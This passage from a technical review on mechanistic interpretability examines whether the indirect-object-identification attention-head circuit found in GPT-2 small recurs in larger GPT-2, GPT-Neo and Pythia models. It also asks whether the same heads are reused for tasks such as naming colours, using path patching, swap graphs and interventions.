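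Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) searched more fully in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They wanted to compare IOI with naming the colour of an object, which GPT-2 small does badly, so they first had to find the IOI circuit in a larger model. GPT-2 medium gave the right name the higher logit on all 1,000 of their IOI prompts.

They followed the path-patching procedure from GPT-2 small closely, but in their worked example the replacement activations come from a prompt in which the other person is the giver, instead of one with three unrelated names. This patch both removes evidence for the right name and adds evidence for the wrong one, so the effect sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable.

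The first round of patching, with the logits as the receiver, found a large set of name movers, including 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. These heads attend mainly to the IO name, and the more they attend to it, the more their output raises its score.

A later test, from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), uses only the model's weights and also classifies all the mover heads that Merullo and colleagues found as name-copying heads. It finds 31 other name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium. Like the copy score, this test does not depend on where the heads attend on IOI prompts. Some of the 31 could be backup name movers, but finding out would require ablating the main name movers.

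The second round used the queries of 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15 as receivers. The list leaves out 18.5, which the paper elsewhere counts among the three most important name movers for IOI, but trying different subsets of name movers made no noticeable difference. This round found three S-inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper gives as 13.13 in its main text and 13.14 in an appendix. The third is more likely to be 13.13, because the plots of attention patterns and the paper's later interventions also use that number. Head 12.3 also has a small direct effect on the logits, lowering the score of whatever name it attends to.

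The third round used the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receivers. The heads with the largest effects also scored highly as duplicate-token or induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 are among the heads that contribute.

| Role | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others |
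| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 (or 13.14) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 (lower the IO name) | 19.1 (lowers the repeated name) |

This is evidence for recurrence in the strictest sense, because each round tests a connection as well as a head. As in GPT-2 small, the early heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, which affect the queries of the name movers.

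The replication is less complete for the rest of the 26-head circuit. Merullo and colleagues state that all the components of the original circuit are active in the larger model, but they ran only three rounds of patching, and reaching the previous-token heads would take a fourth. Their evidence consists of patching, attention patterns and the heads' direct effects on the logits. It does not include a faithfulness test like the one on which the GPT-2 small circuit scored 87%.

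### A negative name mover that helps

Head 19.1 is the clearest difference from GPT-2 small. Like GPT-2 small's negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, it lowers the score of the name it attends to. But it attends to the second "John", the wrong answer, whereas 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary", the right answer, and so reduce the logit difference.

Suppose the other heads give "Mary" a score of 15 and "John" a score of 13. Lowering "Mary" by 1 reduces the difference from 2 to 1, while lowering "John" by 1 increases it to 3. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 lowers "John", and in the first round of patching it had a larger effect than any other head, including every name mover. Ranking heads by their effect on the logit difference would therefore group it with the name movers, even though it lowers a name's score and they raise one.

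Head 19.1 has to find the name that the name movers avoid, so Merullo and colleagues checked whether it depends on the same heads as the name movers do. They path-patched to its queries and found a mostly separate set, in which 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 matter most. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 have no obvious attention pattern. The paper reports that 18.9 tends to attend to colour words, but IOI prompts contain none, so this observation presumably comes from the other task. How these heads direct 19.1 to the repeated name is therefore unknown.

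Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 medium uses separate parts of the residual stream to steer the two kinds of mover, and that this separation may come with scale, though two models are too few to test the link to scale. GPT-2 small also has a weak precedent in backup head 9.7, which lowers the score of the name at S2 but has little effect on the task.

GPT-2 medium also seems to have the harmful kind of negative head. McDougall and colleagues looked for copy suppression in all of its heads, using the weights to check whether a head that receives a prediction of some token attends to earlier copies of that token. The two heads that stood out most in this check are also among the three that most reduce the logit difference on IOI prompts. Head 19.1 increases the logit difference, so it should not be either of them.

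A difference in method may explain why Merullo and colleagues report only one active negative mover. They measured what happens when a head's contribution is replaced, while McDougall and colleagues calculated what each head adds to the logits on a normal run. On the combined evidence, GPT-2 medium has the old role as well as a new one. McDougall and colleagues caution that they do not have a mechanistic account of copy suppression outside GPT-2 small.

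### GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL

Merullo and colleagues also ran the first round of patching, but no later rounds, on the two largest GPT-2 models. They listed the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI in each model and checked what these heads do on both tasks they studied. In GPT-2 large, heads 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17 are name movers. In GPT-2 XL, heads 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4 are name movers, and 39.9 is a negative name mover. These results establish that the last step of the algorithm recurs, but they did not look for the S-inhibition heads or any earlier part of the circuit.

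*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) automatically searches all of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 heads each. The method attaches a mask to every attention block, MLP, head and neuron. Each mask blends the component's activation on a clean prompt with its activation on a corrupted one. Training adjusts all the masks together to switch as many components as possible to their corrupted activations while preserving the model's answer. The circuit consists of the components that still use their clean activations at the end of training.

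For IOI, the resulting circuit still gave the right name the higher logit on more than 95% of prompts. The circuit is spread widely through the model. The paper's summary gives 28 layers with active attention and an average of 7.5 heads in each, but its layer-by-layer listing has 260 heads in 29 layers, about nine per layer.

Those 260 heads are only candidates for the roles. Haider and colleagues note that their masks show which components are necessary but not which ones exchange information. The claim of necessity also needs qualification, because the search removed all attention from layers 40 and 41, yet Merullo and colleagues list 40.4 and 41.9 among the ten heads with the largest direct effects in GPT-2 XL. One likely reason is redundancy, since a search for a small set of components that can do the task may drop heads that the intact model uses if others can replace them.

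### How swap graphs work

Tracing connections head by head is slow in a model with more than a thousand heads. Alexandre Variengien, who had also worked on the GPT-2 small circuit, developed a method for finding what information each component carries without tracing connections. The method replaces what a head receives on one prompt with what it receives on another. If the model's output barely changes, the head probably passes on the same information for both prompts.

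The method examines one component at a time, on a set of about 100 IOI prompts:

1. Choose two prompts, $x$ and $x'$. Run the model on $x$, but give the component under study the input it would have had on $x'$. Everything else runs as usual.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions move, using the KL divergence $d(x, x')$ between the probabilities for the next token with and without the swap.
3. Repeat this for every ordered pair of prompts. With 100 prompts, that makes 9,900 swaps per component.
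4. Convert the divergences into similarities, with
$$w(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$
where $\sigma$ is the 25th percentile of all the divergences. Swaps that hardly matter get weights near 1, and most of the others get weights near 0.
5. Treat the prompts as points in a network, with the weights as the strengths of the links, and let a standard algorithm divide them into clusters of strongly linked prompts.
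6. Compare the clusters with known features of the prompts, such as the IO name or which of the two names comes first.

Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the IO name, so swapping its activations between two prompts makes little difference if the IO name is "Mary" in both. If the IO name is "Mary" in one and "Anna" in the other, the head copies the wrong name and the predictions change. The clusters should therefore match the IO name.

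The adjusted Rand index measures how well they match. Let $R$ be the share of all pairs of prompts on which the clusters and the feature agree, meaning that both put the two prompts together or both keep them apart. Some agreement would arise by chance, so the index subtracts the expected value:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]}.$$

The index is 1 for an exact match and about 0 for unrelated groupings. If a feature and a component's clusters each split 100 prompts in half, the index is 0.64 when 90 prompts fall on the matching side and 0.15 when 70 do.

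Two prompts can also fall into one cluster when the component stores different information for each but later steps don't use the difference. If a component stores the sum of two numbers and the final output depends only on whether the sum is even, then sums of 4 and 6 will look identical. Measuring the full set of next-token probabilities reduces this risk, because two outputs are then less likely to match by chance. Limiting the features to a few possible values also reduces it, so most of the experiments used only five names.

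### Known and unexpected results in small models

On GPT-2 small, the method recovered much of what path patching had already shown. The outputs of head 9.9 clustered by IO name, except that some prompts about a bone grouped together across names, for reasons that remain unclear. The head's queries formed two clusters according to which name came first. The outputs of the S-inhibition heads clustered first by name order and then by the repeated name, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the position signal outweighs the token signal.

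Some results were less clear. The weak induction head 5.9 showed no interpretable structure. Even for head 9.9, measuring swaps by the logit difference instead of the KL divergence blurred the clusters, and they disappeared with a narrower $\sigma$.

The Mistral research project trained "battlestar", a new model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. Path patching found counterparts in battlestar to both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. Surprisingly, the outputs of one S-inhibition counterpart, head 8.3, grouped mainly by the gender of the repeated name and only secondarily by name order. This result held when the number of names rose from five to 88.

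Re-examining GPT-2 small then showed that backup head 9.7 also encodes gender. The task does not require this information, which can distinguish the two names only when their genders differ. How the models use it is not known. Neither head is among the most important in its model, but both results show that a head can have the connections expected for a known role and also carry information that the original description omits.

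### What heads encode in four models

Variengien applied swap graphs to every attention head and MLP at the END position in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B. EleutherAI, a research group, trained the last two on the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. The comparison used eight hand-chosen features.

All four models have a group of heads whose clusters match the IO name. In GPT-2 small, this group overlaps with the known name movers, so the corresponding heads in the other models are candidates for the same role. The group is most distinct in the two GPT-2 models.

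All four also have heads that match name order, the repeated name or the repeated name's gender. These are candidates for S-inhibition, because the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry information about name order and the repeated name. Heads encode gender in models of different sizes and from different developers, so the battlestar result is less likely to be a quirk of one training run.

The MLPs matched the hand-chosen features less well. Their clusters resembled one another, often with an index above 0.5, but even the best-matching feature, the object being given, had an index of only about 0.1 to 0.25. Inspecting a few suggested that they respond to how the prompt ends, for example with "said to" or "give it to".

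GPT-Neo and Pythia have more components that match none of the eight features well than the GPT-2 models do, although many of the index values are still clearly above zero. The reason is unclear because these two models are both the largest in the comparison and the only ones not trained on OpenAI's data. The poorer fit could come from size, training, or a list of features that suited GPT-2 small to begin with.

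Many of the clusters in the larger models are indistinct, so one experiment tested whether they are meaningful by giving each component the input from a random prompt in the same cluster. If the clusters are meaningful, this should change the logit difference little. Large clusters from swap graphs preserved the logit difference better than large clusters from comparing activations directly, though the two methods did about equally well with small clusters. The clusters therefore contain information about how the models work, whether or not the chosen features describe it correctly.

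### Rewriting the information

A stronger test than describing a group of heads is to change the information in them and predict what the model will do, because the prediction can be wrong. Variengien ran two experiments of this kind.

The first targeted the candidate name movers, the heads that rank near the top both for attention from END to the IO name and for how well their clusters match that name. On each prompt, these heads received input from a prompt with a different IO name, using a fixed substitute for each original name (one for "Mary", another for "Anna"). If these heads are name movers, the model should predict the substitute.

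In all four models, the original name became less probable and the substitute more probable as more heads were changed. In the larger models, however, the substitute never became as probable as the original name had been, even when more than 10% of the heads were changed. In GPT-2 small, the substitute's probability dropped suddenly when the selection grew to include the negative name movers, which then suppressed the substitute instead of the original name.

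The second experiment aimed one step earlier, at the components that match name order, the repeated name or its gender. It used only components in the top 10% by importance, and included MLPs as well as heads. Each group received an input that made the IO name look like the one to avoid:

- Components that encode name order received a prompt with the opposite order.
- Components that encode the repeated name received a prompt in which that name was the IO.
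- Components that encode gender received a prompt in which the repeated name had the gender of the original IO name.

If the models use the same algorithm as GPT-2 small, the name movers should attend to "John". In GPT-2 small, the logit difference went from 3.8 to −2.9, so the wrong name's logit was now higher by almost as much as the right name's had been. That is close to the −3.16 that Wang and colleagues reached by inverting both signals in the four known S-inhibition heads. Selecting components by swap graph therefore worked nearly as well in this model as using the circuit that path patching had found.

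Changing fewer than 3% of the heads also gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one in GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, but by a smaller margin than in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, the logit difference never fell below zero. The name-order and repeated-name components had the most influence in all four models.

Breaking the mechanism is not enough to produce these results. As a control, the same components received inputs from random prompts, which removes their information without reversing it. This always reduced the logit difference less than the targeted change did. Losing the information should also leave the logit difference near zero, with no preference between the names, rather than below zero.

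The attention of the candidate name movers changed in the predicted direction too:

| Model | Attention to the repeated name (S1), before → after | Attention to IO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.40 → 0.18 |

This is how the S-inhibition heads act in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, attention ended up split almost evenly between the two names, which fits the weaker reversal.

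These numbers support the claim that GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo use at least part of the same algorithm. In both models, some components carry information about the repeated name, and this information affects which name later heads copy. The numbers also give some support to the claim about roles, since one small group of heads behaves like S-inhibition heads and another like name movers. They do not establish that the first group acts directly on the queries of the second, because the information could pass through other heads or MLPs. Testing for a direct effect would require path patching between the two groups.

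The larger models may have resisted the changes because they are more robust to patching in general, because the eight features only approximate what their heads encode, or because they have other routes to the answer that the experiments did not change. In Pythia, changing more components did not steadily lower the logit difference, which suggests that some of the selected components counteract the others.

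Other routes are especially worth considering in GPT-Neo. *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a forum post suggesting further research, says that the GPT-Neo model the same size as GPT-2 small does IOI "via composition of MLPs". This would mean that MLPs feeding one another do work that attention heads do in GPT-2 small. The replies describe this GPT-Neo model as unusual for its size. Wang and colleagues had proposed that dropout causes backup name movers. One commenter recalls that this model was trained without dropout, but another says it seems to have some backup heads anyway. These are informal remarks about a model with a small fraction of GPT-Neo-2.7B's parameters, so they are weak evidence against the rewriting results. But those results would look much the same if MLPs carried part of the signal, because the second experiment changed MLPs along with heads.

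## Are the same heads used for other tasks?

GPT-2 medium also uses most of its IOI heads to name the colour of an object in a list. Two other tasks share far fewer components with IOI. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for IOI don't overlap with the ten most important for naming colours. Reuse matters for recurrence because a head that helps with many kinds of text is more likely to appear in another model than one that helps only with IOI.

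### The Colored Objects task

Merullo and colleagues adapted the Colored Objects task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt starts with a solved example, which consists of a list of three coloured objects, a question about the colour of one of them, and the answer. A second list follows, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, with the question of what colour the pencil is. The prompt stops where the answer should begin, and the model should predict "Blue".

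On 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 medium always predicted one of the three colours in the second list, so the solved example was enough to show the model what kind of answer to give. It predicted the right colour only 49.6% of the time, whereas guessing among the three would be right 33% of the time.

Colored Objects sentences look nothing like IOI sentences, but the two tasks have a similar structure. In both, one word occurs twice ("John" in IOI, "pencil" in Colored Objects), and the answer is one of several candidates earlier in the text. The repeated word is itself the wrong answer in IOI but points to the right one in Colored Objects.

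### How GPT-2 medium finds the colour

Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit with three rounds of path patching, as they had for IOI. They took the replacement activations from prompts that differed only in which object the question was about.

The first round, with the logits as the receiver, found mover heads. Head 15.14 accounted for 28% of the logit difference and 16.15 for 13%, while 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 contributed less. All five are also name movers in IOI. In this task they attend to the colours in the second list and raise the score of whichever colour they attend to. Head 19.1, the negative mover with the largest effect on IOI, contributed about 1%.

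The second round used the movers' queries as the receivers. In IOI this round found the S-inhibition heads, but in Colored Objects it found 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, and to a lesser extent 13.3. These heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads, attend from the end of the prompt mainly to the second "pencil" and to the word "color" in the question. They seem to steer the movers towards the right word, whereas S-inhibition heads steer them away from a wrong one.

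If content gatherers carry all the information about which object the question concerns, the model should guess among the three colours without them. Merullo and colleagues tested this by blocking these heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9% on average. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to only the second "pencil" also reduced accuracy to about chance. Blocking their attention to "color" did not lower accuracy, perhaps because other parts of the prompt also indicate that the answer is a colour.

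The third round, with the values of the content gatherers as receivers, identified duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3. These heads attend from the second "pencil" to the first or to the token after it, and they overlap heavily with the early heads of the IOI circuit. It remains unclear how a pointer to "pencil" leads the movers to "blue", the word before it.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
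|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads |
| Steer the movers | S-inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, away from the repeated name | Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, towards the right colour |
| Copy the answer | Movers such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 | Mostly the same heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover 19.1 | Almost no effect |

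### Counting the shared heads

Merullo and colleagues measured the overlap by keeping the 2% most important heads at each round of patching. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of the 32 heads found across both tasks, or 78%. Of the other seven, the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the Colored Objects circuit.

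An overlap of 25 heads is far more than chance would produce. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads common to flattery and lying, compares its counts with the overlap expected by chance, which averages $K^2/N$ for two random sets of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and the two circuits have 29 and 28, so random sets of those sizes would share about two. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the real ones would be a fairer comparison and would raise the expected overlap, but probably not close to 25.

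The exact percentage of overlap means less, because it depends on which circuit it is measured against and on the threshold for including a head. The same 25 heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found that the circuits for a grammar task and an arithmetic task overlapped by about 20% when they included weaker heads, but hardly at all when they included only the strongest. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% as the smallest threshold that included the relevant heads for both IOI and Colored Objects, and they acknowledge that there is no settled rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit.

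Two circuits can also share heads without sharing the connections between them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compared two circuits for IOI itself that had 64% of their components in common but only 4% of their connections. Each circuit contained about 70% of all the components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%, so the 64% overlap is only about 10 percentage points above chance. Hanna and colleagues report an automatically found circuit that included at least 90% of the components of the published IOI circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%.

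In GPT-2 medium, the early heads act on the S-inhibition heads in one task and on the content gatherers in the other. Both of these groups then act on the movers. Of the connections traced in the three rounds, only those from the movers to the logits can therefore be the same in both tasks. The 78% overlap is stronger evidence that the tasks share parts than that they share a mechanism.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* mentions the 78% figure and raises a different objection, that two tasks can share a component simply because every task depends on it. The paper compared circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one search method, the circuits for two tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit, with an average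 gap of 0.7 percentage points.

However, most of that overlap came from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs, and one of the three heads attended mainly to the start of the text. This objection is weaker for GPT-2 medium, where the count includes only heads, but it still applies to the induction and duplicate-token heads, which could help with almost any text that repeats itself.

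### Two tasks with less overlap

Tracing other tasks in the same model is a better way to check whether any two tasks would share heads. Merullo and colleagues traced two more tasks in GPT-2 medium, with 200 prompts for each.

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense. The circuit for this task has nine heads and nine MLPs, and the MLPs do most of the comparing. Three of its heads, the induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9, are also in the IOI circuit.

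In the world capitals task, the model completes "The capital of France is". Early MLPs add information about the country at the position of "France", and later heads attend there and raise the score of "Paris". The circuit for this task has seven heads and nine MLPs. The only components it shares with the IOI circuit are four mover heads: 16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12. Here, the movers extract something the MLPs have stored at the position they attend to, rather than copying the word there.

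| Task | Shared with IOI, as published | Shared with IOI, heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 3 of 18 components (17%) | 3 of 9 |
| World capitals | 4 of 16 components (25%) | 4 of 7 |

These percentages are not comparable with the 78%. Their denominator is the size of the new circuit, which would give 89% for Colored Objects. They also count MLPs, which could not match anything because the IOI analysis left them out. If only heads are counted, more than half of the world capitals circuit overlaps with IOI. The greater-than figure may also be slightly low because it excludes head 14.14. The paper counts this head as shared with Colored Objects but not with IOI, although its own IOI analysis lists it among the movers.

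The contrast with Colored Objects is large on any of these counts, so GPT-2 medium doesn't use the same heads for everything. Which heads a task shares with IOI depends on what the task requires. Greater-than involves matching a repeated pattern and shares induction heads with IOI, while world capitals involves extracting an answer from an earlier word and shares mover heads. Colored Objects requires both operations and shares both types of head.

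Part of the overlap may arise because the tasks require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes this problem in its own comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers, where heads that work on both might be combining evidence or just producing the answer. IOI and Colored Objects both end with copying a word from the prompt, so we would expect them to share mover heads even if the model chose the word in unrelated ways.

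### Repairing the Colored Objects circuit

The most interesting evidence for reuse comes from heads that the model uses poorly on the Colored Objects task. The S-inhibition heads are active, but they attend to all three candidate colours and the answer to the solved example, so they suppress the right colour along with the wrong ones. Replacing these heads' activations with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover 19.1 mostly attends to the first token of the prompt and has very little effect.

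Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads are part of a general mechanism for choosing among candidates, correcting where they attend should fix the model's errors. They forced S-inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and negative mover head 19.1 to split their attention from the end of the prompt equally between the two wrong colours ("black" and "yellow" in the pencil example). The rest of the model ran as usual.

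| Heads aimed at the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes and affected the movers as the IOI circuit predicts. On the prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across the heads that Merullo and colleagues had not modified, the increase in contribution tended to be larger for those with a larger direct effect before the change (a rank correlation of 0.69).

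The change in the mover heads is stronger evidence of reuse than the gain in accuracy. Head 19.1 lowers the score of any word it attends to, so making it attend to the two wrong answers would help even if the model had no larger mechanism. Head 12.3 could also help slightly through its direct effect on the logits, though Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement. The S-inhibition heads must act mostly through later heads, and in IOI they are known to turn the movers' attention away from certain words. Here they did the same with colours, in a prompt of a completely different form. This is good evidence that S-inhibition and copying work as a unit that the model can apply to more than names.

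The experiment shows that the later heads can use a correct signal, but it doesn't show whether the earlier heads can produce one, or whether the model ever uses this unit for colours without intervention. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could direct the heads' attention to them, and working that out is the hard part of the task. Merullo and colleagues also did not try the same intervention on other middle-layer heads, which would have tested how specific the effect is to S-inhibition heads.

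"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" suggests that GPT-2 medium fails to aim the S-inhibition heads on its own because the information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so content gatherer 12.15 cannot pass information to S-inhibition head 12.3. A deeper model might have more S-inhibition heads in later layers, where the information would be complete. This explanation is speculation, and it doesn't account for every error. For example, mover head 19.15 is oversensitive to "brown" and sometimes promotes it even when the word occurs only in the solved example.

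### S-inhibition heads and lists in GPT-2 small

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues looked for a more general description of what the S-inhibition heads do, this time in GPT-2 small. In their Laundry List task, a prompt names some objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. IOI is similar to the shortest possible version of this task, with two names, one of which is repeated.

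The S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they do to the repeated name in IOI. The model still did badly on longer lists and tended to choose the last object even when it was wrong. To find out whether the S-inhibition heads were responsible, Merullo and colleagues took three directions from these heads' weights and set the heads' outputs to different combinations of them. Each region of this three-dimensional space made mover head 9.9 attend to a different place in the list, such as the first object or the third. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and broke up, which may partly explain why the model does badly on long lists.

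Choosing the region that matched the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. As in the repair experiment, the researchers supplied the answer's position, so the result shows what the heads can control but not how the model normally sets them.

On ordinary web text, these heads are most active in lists and other places where a repeat would be wrong, and they often attend from a comma to the items already mentioned. This suggests that their usual function is to avoid repetition. If so, training on any large collection of text could produce similar heads, and IOI would be one small use of them. However, this evidence comes from inspecting examples and is weaker than evidence from interventions.

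Merullo and colleagues found that larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also get worse at the Laundry List task as the lists get longer, though more slowly. They did not establish whether those models use the same mechanism.

### Less overlap in GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL

For the two largest GPT-2 models, Merullo and colleagues compared only the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task:

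| Model | Heads in the model | Ten heads as a share of all | Heads in both top tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 1.4% | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0.8% | 0 |

The five shared heads in GPT-2 large are all movers. In GPT-2 XL, the top ten heads for IOI include four name movers and one negative name mover. These five play the same roles on Colored Objects, but none is among the ten most important heads for that task.

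Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network has more paths through it, so more heads can do each job and two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same ones. They did not test this, but later work provides some relevant numbers.

Two tasks may share no important heads because many heads can copy names. Judging by the weights alone, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* counts 71 such heads in GPT-2 XL. If each task drew its ten most important heads at random from those 71, the two sets would have no head in common about one time in five. A complete lack of overlap is therefore unsurprising if many of XL's copying heads are interchangeable.

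The explanation is hard to extend to other models, because larger models don't generally have more copying heads. The same paper reports 27 in Pythia 6.9B, 23 in Pythia 12B and 14 in Llama-3.1 70B, which has more than four times as many heads as GPT-2 XL. The Llama count uses a slightly different cut-off to allow for a larger vocabulary, but that is unlikely to hide a large increase. If spare copying heads are the reason for the lower overlap, GPT-2 XL may be unusual.

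Alternatively, heads in larger models may be more specialised, which would also reduce reuse, even without an increase in the number of paths. The paper sorted 20 operations into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation) and measured the share of classified heads that performed operations from more than one category. This share was 38% in GPT-2 XL, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. But it was also 11% in Llama-3.1 8B, so part of the difference probably comes from the design of the Llama models rather than their size.

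The ten-head cut-off alone could explain some of the decline. Ten heads are 2.6% of GPT-2 medium but only 0.8% of GPT-2 XL, so the comparison becomes stricter as the models grow, and *K-MSHC* found less overlap among the strongest heads. Ablating the IOI movers in GPT-2 XL and measuring the effect on the colours task would test whether the tasks share heads more directly than comparing two short lists.

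### Later work on larger models

Few later experiments test the IOI heads on a second task in models above a billion parameters. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studies a different task in Gemma-3-4B and two other models, in which the prompt gives a rule such as to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. Patching showed that the middle layers encode whether the condition holds, and that only later layers encode the answer word. IOI follows a similar order, in which the model identifies the name to avoid before the name-mover heads copy the other one, but this does not establish that the two tasks share heads.

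The same paper suggests caution about general-purpose steering. In all three models, a learned direction that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly had practically no effect on a different pair of words. The S-inhibition direction in GPT-2 small, by contrast, works whichever names are in the prompt, so some directions that control a choice between words may generalise while others do not.

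Ablation shows that copying heads can also be fairly specific. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* removed the heads in Pythia 12B with the highest name-copying scores and tested the model on repeating names. Accuracy fell from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect. On a set of other tasks, accuracy stayed at about 90% after the name-copying heads were removed. The researchers had chosen those tasks because they relied on mostly different heads, so the result shows that some tasks don't need the name-copying heads but gives little evidence about how many do.

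Several other recent studies, on tasks unrelated to IOI, find shared functions but limited sharing of heads. *Weight Patching* (2026) found a stable division of labour between attention heads and MLP neurons across six instruction-following tasks, but the top-ranked heads overlapped little between tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse words from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of factual relation returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a common part that worked across the relations. Two tasks can therefore have different lists of heads and still partly share a mechanism, as the movers in GPT-2 XL already suggested.

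*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. Across two styles of prompt for the same task, 73% of these heads were the same, and they produced the same outputs. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, but a head used for two tasks often produced a different output for each.

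## Do the components recur across the Pythia models?

Tigges and colleagues found the main chain of the circuit in all four Pythia sizes in which they tested for it, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each, early heads that detect the repeated name feed S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers. Unlike GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four models has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Copy suppression, which works against the right answer in GPT-2 small, can also help in Pythia by making the repeated name a less likely answer.

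### Why Pythia suits the question

EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size, for 300 billion tokens. Differences between their circuits should therefore come mainly from size, although chance also contributes because each size is a single training run. Differences between Pythia and GPT-2 small are harder to attribute to size because the data and architecture also differ.

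Tigges and colleagues measured how well models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters do the task. They tested the algorithm in four of them, Pythia 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B. They left out Pythia 70M because it does not learn IOI, and they didn't search for circuits in Pythia 6.9B and 12B because of the compute required. By the end of training, all the models except Pythia 70M reach roughly the same logit difference, so the comparison is between models that do the task about equally well.

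### The circuit in Pythia 160M

Pythia 160M has the same layout as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Tigges and colleagues traced its circuit by path patching, with the other person as the giver in the replacement prompts, as in the study of GPT-2 medium. The circuit has 14 heads:

| Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.6 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | None |
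| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.1 |
| Copy suppression | The negative name movers | 8.9 (helps), 9.5 (harms) |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads | None listed |

These heads connect in the same order as in GPT-2 small, from head 2.6 through the induction and S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers. The S-inhibition heads again supply both a token signal and a position signal. The induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the first name movers are all one layer earlier than in GPT-2 small.

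The copy suppression heads also act directly on the logits, but they are not steered by the S-inhibition heads. Some of GPT-2 small's self-repair recurs too. After the name movers are ablated, heads 9.1 and 9.5 suppress the correct answer less, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small.

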